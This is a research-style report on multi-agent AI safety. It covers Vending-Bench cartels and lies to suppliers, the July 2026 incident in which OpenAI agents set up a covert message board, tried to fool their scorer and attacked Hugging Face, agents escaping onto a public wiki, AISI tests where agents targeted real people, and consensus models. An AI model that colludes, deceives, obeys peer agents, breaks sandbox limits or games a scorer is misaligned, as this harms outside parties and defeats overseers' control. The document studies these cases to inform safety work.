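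Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and threatened price wars after Anthropic removed the training. Anderson therefore overstates the change in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* by writing that lying, cartels, threats and refused refunds "disappeared". Anthropic itself refers only to the single-player version, which has no rival agents to form a cartel with.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of this training, because Opus 4.8 was a new model with other changes that may explain part of the difference. A clean test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether they received this training. Anthropic says it investigates how individual training environments affect its models' behaviour, which gives its explanation more weight than the comparison alone would, but the system card does not include the measurements behind this finding.

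If Anthropic is right, the training made the model harder to cheat but also more willing to cheat others. Without it, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also paid roughly twice as much for its goods.

The loss of business training probably does not account for the whole drop in earnings. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 forgot useful information as a result. At the lower effort level, the earnings gap between the models shrank from about $7,900 to about $2,200.

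When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, its reasoning tended to mention the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ethics and integrity. An agent that declines to collude because it expects a penalty may collude in a system where it expects none.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper that describes Vending-Bench, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5.2 took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and finished in 12th place. Other Claude models have used the belief that they are in a simulation to excuse bad behaviour. Vending-Bench results may therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in a real business.

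### Copies of one model are not independent

Most of the agents in these Arena games ran on different models, but each group in the climate game ran on a single one. In the green scenarios with hidden payoffs and no personas, groups of four agents reached an equilibrium in more than 95% of runs. The agents never communicated or saw one another's choices. They were copies of one model that read the same story and drew similar conclusions, which can look like skilful cooperation.

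Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview behave more consistently than less capable Claude models when the same situation is repeated or described differently. Consistency makes a single agent easier to predict, but it also makes copies of that agent more likely to make the same mistake. This problem may grow as models improve.

Suppose the retailer uses three agents to check its mailing list for customers who have opted out, and each agent misses 10% of them. If the agents' mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of those customers (0.1³). If the agents are copies that always miss the same customers, the second and third catch no one new, and the figure remains 10%.

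Real copies fall somewhere in between. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent agents to which a group of copies is equivalent:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always choose alike. With 100 copies and a correlation of only 0.2, the effective number is 100 / 20.8, or about 5. The share of agents that break a rule will then vary between runs as much as it would among about five independent agents. Runs in which hardly any agents break the rule, and runs in which most do, will both be far more common than they would be with 100 independent agents.

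Anderson argues that this makes some failures more dangerous. If a model behaves well in general but misbehaves in one particular context, every copy that meets that context may misbehave at about the same time, even if the copies don't influence each other. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The same advice would help the retailer, whose reviewers are useful only if they make different mistakes.

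### Telling a disposition from an effect of the group

The simplest control is to run each agent alone with the same instructions and tools. However, the share of individual agents that break a rule is not directly comparable with the share of teams that include a rule-breaker. Suppose that 30% of agents break a rule when they work alone. Among teams of five such agents, 83% would include at least one rule-breaker (1 − 0.7⁵), even if the agents had no influence on one another. Comparing these two figures would wrongly suggest a large group effect.

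To avoid this, researchers can group the isolated runs into artificial teams and compare these with real teams. Each artificial team should contain runs of the same task, because copies tend to break rules on the same tasks. If this overlap were complete, only 30% of the artificial teams would include a rule-breaker, and a rate of 83% in real teams would be strong evidence of a group effect.

Solo runs of Vending-Bench show that models can lie to suppliers even without rival agents. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda and soon after told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so ordinary memory errors don't count. Solo games can't provide evidence about cartels, because a cartel needs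 at least two sellers.

To study behaviour that needs a group, researchers can mix models. If one model's agents start to break a rule and agents on a different model follow, a shared disposition is a less likely explanation than if all the agents were copies of one model. If the other agents never follow, the behaviour probably depends on something in the first model. In the games with Fable 5, the cartels included Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.5, so they needed one model that proposed a deal and another willing to accept it. A drawback of replacing some copies with a different model is that the remaining copies also have fewer agents like themselves to deal with.

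Replaying messages avoids that drawback. A researcher records everything one agent received up to a certain point and gives the same record to new agents running on several models. Any difference in what they do next must come from the model or from chance. The researcher can then keep the model fixed and change a single message, for example by removing another agent's report that it bypassed a safeguard. If the new agents no longer bypass the safeguard, the message influenced them. If they still bypass it, their shared model or the rest of the record is the more likely cause.

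In the same system card, Anthropic describes a related method that the UK AI Security Institute used on single agents. The institute gave models a record in which they had supposedly begun to sabotage AI safety research, and measured how often they continued. Opus 4.7 never did, Opus 4.8 did 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 7% of the time. The institute saw no sabotage from Opus 4.8 when it had no such record.

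Replays work best for studying an agent's next few actions, because the recorded messages stay the same even if the agent does something new. The agent may also notice that the record is artificial. Replays are therefore better for testing whether one message matters than for predicting how a whole group will develop.

### Dispositions that need the right system

A model's disposition may not show until a system lets the model act on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of its behaviour, and reports that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. Yet Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its Arena games. The two results are compatible because a test can reveal a tendency to form cartels only if the model has competitors and a way to communicate with them.

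A change to the system may also help only with certain models. Closing the email channel in the Arena would have prevented explicit agreements between Opus 5 and its rivals, though they might still have matched prices without communicating. Opus 5.5 made no such agreements, so closing the channel would have prevented none. Similarly, the harm from dividing work in the AI consultancy nearly vanished with a newer model, so a redesign aimed at that harm would have had little to fix.

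A deployer can undo a carefully tested design by changing the model. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra in the single-player games for about an eighth of the cost, so a business might reasonably switch to Sol and change nothing else. But Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, while Andon Labs never saw Astra lie.

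## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose which factor to vary. Nobody planned the July 2026 incident as an experiment, and several possible causes were present at once. OpenAI investigated it and gave three outside researchers six days at its offices, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

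The transcripts were so long that the researchers left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The main events are well documented, but the findings about motives are less certain.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must use a given software vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a *flag*. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

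Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that would later call itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible, because the bug it had to use could not reveal the flag. It left a message in the package store asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and replied, and within six hours 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the package store as a message board.

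The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. Some thought that private data on Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked. On July 11, about 700 agents took part in an attack that used exposed credentials and security flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data.

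Early the next day, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20. OpenAI's scorer had never checked the transcripts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of what the agents did improved their scores.

### What the agents hoped to gain

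Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An AI classifier labelled every motive it found in each agent's reasoning, so one agent can count towards several rows.

| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
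| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When the classifier had to assign each agent one main motive, it gave the scorer as the motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

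The most common motive therefore rested on a perceived incentive that did not exist, though the agents' mistake was understandable. The instructions ruled out other methods, and the paper that introduced ExploitGym describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag. Agents that had read the paper mentioned this check on the board, so newcomers learned about the supposed check along with the method for generating flags.

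If the agents had known how OpenAI scored the tasks, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, though many would probably still have cheated by submitting the flags they had generated. Their mistaken belief about the scoring helps explain why the cheating grew into an attack on another company, but not why they were willing to cheat.

### What the design contributed

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the specified vulnerability. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22%, for which none of its models had produced a correct answer. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted correct flags however the agent had obtained them. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

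This is good evidence that the tasks influenced behaviour, because the agents did not choose which tasks they got. The comparison assumes that OpenAI ran each task about equally often. It also cannot show whether agents turned to the board because a task was impossible or just very hard.

OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. More time could have this effect without making an agent more willing to cheat. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of finding and joining the board each hour would have about a 10% chance after ten hours and just over a 50% chance after three days.

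Agents could leave messages in the shared package store, and because the agents were launched simultaneously, others were there to read them. The store also let agents pass on their work. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with the newer agent.

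The board did not depend on one unusual agent. Other agents had started communicating in a different part of the store about five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its first message, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about them. An earlier board had existed since May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another. OpenAI erased that board on July 6, when it rebuilt the store after an outage, but agents were communicating again two days later.

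The board's return is evidence both that the package store gave agents an opportunity to communicate in this way and that the main model involved was disposed to do so. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier board existed. Rebuilding the store removed the messages and some security flaws, but not anything the model had learned about communicating in this way.

The clearest evidence that design mattered comes from a test OpenAI ran after the incident, which measured how often a model running ExploitGym tasks compromised systems that were off limits. In preliminary experiments, replacing the simpler test prompts with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce that rate to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI does not name the model, and it changed the scaffold and the prompt together. The result still suggests that the model's tendency to attack other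 systems depended heavily on its prompt and scaffold.

### What the agents contributed

The agents generally understood that they were breaking the rules. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task and the other agents' behaviour were part of its situation, but neither forced it to continue.

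OpenAI traces this willingness partly to training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. During one of the training runs for this model, agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often. Some of these attempts earned high scores, which reinforced the behavior.

During training, one agent also tried to break out without encouragement from peers. On May 8, four days before the first message on the earlier board, it could not complete a spreadsheet task because it needed files from the internet, so it tried to get around the restrictions by misusing the package store.

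By July, agents were also deferring to one another. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it recognised it had no permission to harm Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no more authority than the first.

The agents' readiness to accept a peer's decision led to an attack in one case but prevented a deceptive email in another. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea.

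### Volunteers and free-riders

The board resembled a public-goods game, because an agent could use the others' discoveries without contributing any of its own. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to exploit this. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, but they also shared what they found and took on jobs that mainly helped others.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that the group could learn something about the scorer. The volunteers often had little to lose. Many thought they had already failed because they had seen a flag they were not supposed to have, and others had little of their budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before accepting such an experiment, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

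The absence of observed free-riding is also fairly weak evidence. The researchers ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts, including one for agents helping their peers, but none for free-riding. They also describe an agent that proposed a risky experiment, which several others tried, but cancelled it when its own turn came to protect its score. The agent may not have intended to free-ride, but it benefited from the others' tests while avoiding the risk.

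### The agents that declined

Not every agent that saw the board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. OpenAI quotes others, including one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Agents could therefore refuse to take part under this design.

Refusals are hard to count, because an agent that took no part in the attack may have been busy with something else or may have stopped running before it had the chance. It is also unclear why some agents refused and others didn't. The refusers may have had different tasks or read different messages, or copies of the same model may have made different decisions by chance.

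No agent is known to have warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it, though none of them looked for one. A clear reporting channel might have helped the second group but would probably not have been enough for the first.

### The subagent-training explanation

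OpenAI trains its most advanced models to work in teams. One agent can start several subagents, give them parts of a job and exchange information with them through an official tool. When OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases of agents communicating without this tool. Typically, an agent left a note in shared storage, often for its own later use. Another agent came across the note, realised that other agents were present and started using the same place to communicate.

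OpenAI believes that the models learned from training with the official tool that working with other agents was useful, so they looked for other ways to do it when the tool was missing. Training then reinforced this behaviour. During one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

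This evidence concerns why agents contacted one another, not why they obeyed one another. Anderson reports that OpenAI also considers subagent training an important reason for the agents' deference. This is plausible because a subagent's job is to carry out another agent's instructions, and a model trained for that job may treat a message from an unfamiliar agent as an assignment. Wijk and colleagues mention a similar suggestion from one researcher but did not investigate it.

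The model may instead have learned to cooperate because sharing information led to higher scores, whether or not it had ever used the official tool. Anderson would find this more worrying, since it would mean that the agents had learned cooperation as a general strategy for achieving their goals. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they practise working with subagents. If both versions set up message boards equally often, subagent training is not the main cause.

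### Who the figures leave out

On July 11, the share of board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers. These percentages cover 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

The steep rise in participation is not enough to establish how much the agents influenced one another. The discovery made the attack look more promising to every agent that heard about it, and participation would have risen just as steeply if each agent had used that news to decide independently. Most of the agents were also copies of one model, which makes similar decisions more likely even without influence. The messages assigning work are direct evidence that some agents did influence others, and the agents' reasoning mentions peers.

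The 90% figure also applies only to an unusual group of agents. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have joined the attack more readily because it gave them another way to cheat. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the board's 1,200 users made up 6% of them and the 700 attackers 3.5%. These percentages do not measure the model's willingness to attack either, because most of the other agents probably never saw the board.

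About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal model, but OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model, so we can't tell whether agents on the internal model were more likely to join than those on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were equally likely to join if 95% of all the agents launched ran on the internal model, and 19 times as likely if only half did.

OpenAI searched for transcripts that mention the board and gave Wijk and colleagues 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the internal model and the rest on Sol, about 62% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. This rough comparison suggests that the model made a difference, but the two groups may also have had different budgets or start times.

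### A test that would separate the causes

No known run removed the message board and left everything else the same. OpenAI's early July rebuild of the package store did not isolate the board's effect, because it also closed security flaws and the agents soon had a new board.

A suitable experiment would use agents running the same model, with the same tasks and budgets, and randomly assign each agent to one of two conditions. In the first, agents would share a package store, as they did in July. In the second, each agent would have a private copy of the store, so it could not see or contact the others. The experiment would have to run on a closed network with imitation versions of outside services.

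The researchers should count attempts to attack those services as well as successes. If isolated agents tried as often as agents with a board but usually failed, the board mainly gave agents abilities they lacked alone. If isolated agents rarely tried, the board also changed what agents were willing to do. Each board would count as one observation, so the experiment would need many separate boards.

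A third group could work alone but receive a document containing the technical discoveries from the July board, with no sign that other agents had written it. If this group attacked as often as the agents with a shared board, information probably mattered more than peer pressure. A lower rate would mean that the presence or requests of other agents also contributed to the attacks.

Repeating the experiment with only solvable tasks would show how much the impossible ones mattered, and repeating it with another model would show how far the results depend on the model. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment with the main model from July, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model.

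### The agents on a German wiki

Four researchers described a similar case in September 2026. Their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki), covers about 18,000 posts that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on a little-used German wiki in May, June and early July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, although a name does not necessarily correspond to one agent.

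These agents had to answer a series of questions by looking things up on the web. In one example, they had almost 16 minutes for the first question but only about a minute for each later one. They were supposed to only read web pages, but they found a way to post on the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Most of the activity stopped on June 22, the day after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the site.

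collusion.wiki concludes that this was probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the behaviour did not depend on OpenAI's package store. It may not have depended on impossible tasks either, because short time limits are enough to make another agent's answer valuable. But the researchers could read only the posts and not the agents' reasoning, so they know less about the motives than Wijk and colleagues do.

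Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers soon identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached. The wiki was therefore not an isolated case, but these discoveries do not show how often agents behave this way, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents had the opportunity and did not take it.

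### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

A third case involved a different organisation and another developer's model. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running cybersecurity tests in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Cyber Daily quotes AISI's total of 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026).

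Some of these agents tried to cooperate across runs. One agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 published the login details of its own account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that other agents taking the same test could use it. It later left instructions for coordinating their work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. So improvised cooperation is not limited to OpenAI's models. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic uses similar subagent training, and Anderson suggests that finding out would help test OpenAI's explanation.

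Unlike the Hugging Face figures, AISI's include the number of runs, about 8% of which involved unauthorised action. That rate combines several models. A single model took 17 of the actions, but calculating how much more likely it was to misbehave would require the number of runs for each model.

The agents' beliefs also differed between the two cases. iTnews reports that an agent in AISI's tests seems to have believed that the real developers it targeted were part of the exercise. A clear statement of which people and systems were real might have been enough to stop that agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew that the company was outside their task.

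## Conventions and consensus in large groups, and the comparison with physics

About 1,200 agents used the message board in July 2026, too many for anyone to follow individually. Even a small magnet contains far more atoms than that, yet physicists can predict how it will behave without tracking each one. Several research groups have tried to use physicists' methods to predict how large groups of agents will behave.

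In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points either up or down. It tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat flips atoms at random. Below a critical temperature, most atoms end up pointing the same way. Close to that temperature, regions of aligned atoms become much larger than the distance between atoms, so the details of each atom hardly affect the overall pattern. The pattern still depends on a few general features, such as whether up and down are equivalent and whether the material is a thin film or a solid block.

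Materials that share these features can have different critical temperatures, but near those temperatures their magnetism changes at the same mathematical rates, called *critical exponents*. Such materials belong to the same *universality class*. *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025) also places several models of voters who copy one another in a single universality class, although their copying rules differ.

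Groups of AI agents would be predictable in this way if a few measured numbers were enough to forecast their behaviour, whatever models and prompts they used. A single equation for all groups would still be useful if it required measuring only one number for each model.

### A naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can settle on a shared convention without being asked to. Their groups usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent remembered both choices and the points from its last five interactions. The prompt told agents to maximise their own points and did not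 mention that they belonged to a group.

Early interactions mostly failed, but any name that gained a small lead was more likely to produce a match and so to spread. Groups on all four models came to share a single name, by round 15 with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later with the older Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents and groups that chose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

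All ten letters were equally good, but groups settled on some more often than others. Individual agents' preferences may be one reason. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups. But groups of agents running on Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured some of the ten letters, even though the individual agents showed no significant preference in their first choice.

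To find the source of this bias, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, both consistent with chance. In the third, they chose M 56.3% of the time. This shift came from how the model responded to particular memories. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases, while agents that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45%.

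The group's bias therefore came partly from the model, which already treated the two letters differently, but only after certain experiences. An agent making its first choice has not had those experiences. The researchers found these percentages by giving a single agent each possible memory, so a test of single agents can reveal such a bias if the tester supplies the kinds of history that a group would produce.

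### How many dissenters it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a convention could be overturned. Once a group had agreed on Q or M, the researchers introduced a *committed minority* of agents that always used the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention.

For AI agents, the share of committed agents needed to displace a convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 in a group of 24). The share also depended on which letter the group was using, since the letter that a model's groups tended to favour was harder to displace. Groups on Llama 3.1 that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it even without a committed minority.

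These figures show that no single tipping point applies to all groups of agents, so a designer who knows that one system can tolerate a few faulty agents can't assume the same of another. The Llama 3 agents were in larger groups and remembered three interactions instead of five, so the figures don't compare the models under identical conditions.

### What happens as the group grows

Calling a model for every choice would make experiments with thousands of agents very expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by replacing each model with a table of its choice probabilities. With two words to choose from and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated large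 groups of agents that chose words according to those probabilities.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. A few chance early matches can decide the result in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

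Group size could reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Agents with similar preferences could also form groups that settled on different words. Agents on all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups on GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

Flint and colleagues also wrote an equation for very large groups that tracks the share of agents with each memory. It correctly predicts which word will win without following any individual agent, much as physicists ignore individual atoms. But the equation still needs the model's whole table of probabilities, because the peculiarities of the shared model persist in a large group even though chance differences between agents disappear.

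### An equation from magnetism

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found a much simpler equation in a simpler experiment. Half of the agents started with one opinion and half with the other, and the opinions were meaningless letters, such as k and z. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory and did not see its own previous opinion.

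The researchers describe the state of the group by m, the share of agents that support k minus the share that support z. If 30 of 50 agents support k, m is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If everyone supports k, m is 1, and if everyone supports z, it is −1. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent chooses k follows an S-shaped curve:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(bm)]

The value of tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when the input is large. The number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If b is zero, each agent is equally likely to choose either option.

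Suppose that 60% of agents support k. With b = 0.8, an agent that updates will choose k with a probability of only 58%, so the majority tends to shrink. With b = 1.5, the probability is about 65%, so the majority tends to grow. (The imitation equation for observation networks lacks this effect, because its agents move towards the average without exaggerating it.)

The group stops drifting when updating agents choose k exactly as often as the group already supports it. This happens when

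m = tanh(bm)

With b = 0.8, the only solution is m = 0. Starting from m = 0.2, applying the equation repeatedly gives 0.16, 0.13, 0.10 and so on towards zero, so the group settles at an even split, apart from random fluctuations. With b = 1.5, the same starting point gives 0.29, 0.41, 0.55 and eventually 0.86, where about 93% of agents support k. If the initial majority supports z, the group moves towards −0.86 instead. An even split also satisfies the equation, but even the smallest chance majority will grow towards one of these two values.

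When m is small, tanh(bm) is almost equal to bm, so a small majority grows only if b is greater than 1. The same equation describes a simple magnet in which every atom affects every other, with a higher b corresponding to a lower temperature. Just above b = 1, m grows roughly with the square root of b − 1, which means the critical exponent is 1/2. Raising b from 1.01 to 1.04 therefore about doubles the majority, from 0.17 to 0.33.

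Complete agreement is harder to reach than a majority. With b = 1.5, a group of 50 would usually keep three or four dissenters. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that the last dissenters can switch by chance in a reasonable time only if b is more than about half the natural logarithm of the group size. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, b fell as the group grew, so each model had a size beyond which its agents could not easily agree. The last column of the table is calculated from the condition for complete agreement.

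| Model | Largest group that easily agrees | b at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | above 3.5 |

In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo says every model his team tested "obeys the same mathematical law, with only one number changing between them". The 2024 version of the study reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose agents sometimes moved against a small majority.

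### Adding bias and conversation

The agents in this experiment had no reason to prefer either letter, and the researchers regularly swapped the letters to cancel any small preference that remained. Most real choices are not so neutral. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adds a term for the agents' own preference. In simplified form, the equation becomes

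m = tanh(bm + h)

where h is positive if agents lean towards the first option and negative if they lean towards the second. With b = 0.8 and h = 0.5, the group settles near m = 0.82, although it would have stayed evenly split without the bias.

Okawa tested this equation in small groups, including groups that assigned jobs to a woman or a man and groups that recommended investments. The investment agents soon agreed on portfolios dominated by US stocks, especially at a low *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents reached weaker agreement than groups on a single model. The equation closely predicted this weaker agreement using only numbers fitted to the single-model groups, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to those same groups would be.

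A larger study, *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), allowed agents to give reasons. It ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents on four fairly small models. The agents had different personas, and some links between them were friendly and others unfriendly. They exchanged short messages for eight rounds about mathematics problems or political statements. An extended version of the magnet equation predicted how opinions would change on held-out questions better than the standard alternatives did, and it also worked for new kinds of network.

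These results support the idea that simple equations can forecast how groups of agents behave, but El and colleagues needed more than one number to do it. Their equation includes which answer each agent leans toward, separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links, and a stronger pull from agents that have the correct answer to a mathematics problem. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, as many as 11 to 12% of communities weakened or overturned a clear initial majority, which would rarely happen if agents only followed the majority.

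### Where agents differ from atoms

The analogy allows b to vary between models, since critical temperatures vary between materials too, but b can also change with the prompt, which is a problem. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the same request. Two gave a very different curve with Llama 3 70B, and one made a smaller difference with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the opinions were "yes" and "no" instead of random letters, models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted.

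Conformity estimates can vary widely between experiments. Okawa found negative values for the GPT models, which means they leaned against the majority, while GPT-4 Turbo had been one of the strongest followers in De Marzo and colleagues' tests. Okawa used newer GPT models and a prompt that told agents to update their answer, so either could explain the difference. Sampling temperature was also important in Okawa's debates but made no substantial difference to De Marzo and colleagues' curves. Using the equation for a new system therefore requires measuring b again with that system's model and prompts.

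Influence between agents can also be unequal, unlike in the standard model of a magnet, where two neighbouring atoms affect each other equally. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined strong and weak models in a naming game without rewards. In one version, 12 agents ran on a larger model and 12 on a smaller one from the same family, and each group started with its own meaningless label. The larger model's label won 81% of the time with Claude models, 83% with Qwen 3.5, and 67% with each of GPT-5 and Gemma 4.

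The label could not explain this, because it had no meaning and no answer was correct. Minegishi and colleagues found that larger models more consistently repeat whichever label is most common in their memory, so messages from other agents change their choices less. When they combined three models of similar size from different families, no model clearly dominated. Similarly, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people changed their behaviour more than the agents did, and that agents running on a weaker model had less influence.

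Minegishi and colleagues also describe their results with an equation from physics, in which each model has its own strength. The equation's predictions of how a group would change from one round to the next had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes, which corresponds to about 42% of the variance. They estimated the strengths from the runs themselves and leave open whether the strengths can be measured in advance. Until someone shows how to do that, the equation can describe which model has influence but can't forecast it for a new combination of models.

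Memory also makes agents harder to model than atoms. An atom in the simple magnet responds only to the present state of its neighbours. In the naming game, two agents that have just made the same choice may act differently because their earlier interactions differed. Flint and colleagues could still write an equation, but it had to track 1,365 possible memories instead of one number. De Marzo and colleagues' equation is short partly because their agents had no memory. An agent that keeps notes for days, as agents in real systems often do, has far too many possible memories to list.

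Agents can also learn about the state of their group and try to change it. They might notice that they are split and propose a vote, or that a convention is harmful and warn the others. Anthropic's agents with incompatible programming goals did something like this when they agreed to let the fastest program win. An agent could also read about committed minorities and recruit enough others to form one. The equation m = tanh(bm) does not represent such actions, and the agents whose behavior it described could not take them because they could reply only with one of two letters. Agents in El and colleagues' communities had more freedom because they could exchange messages, but they could not change the network, the question or the rules.

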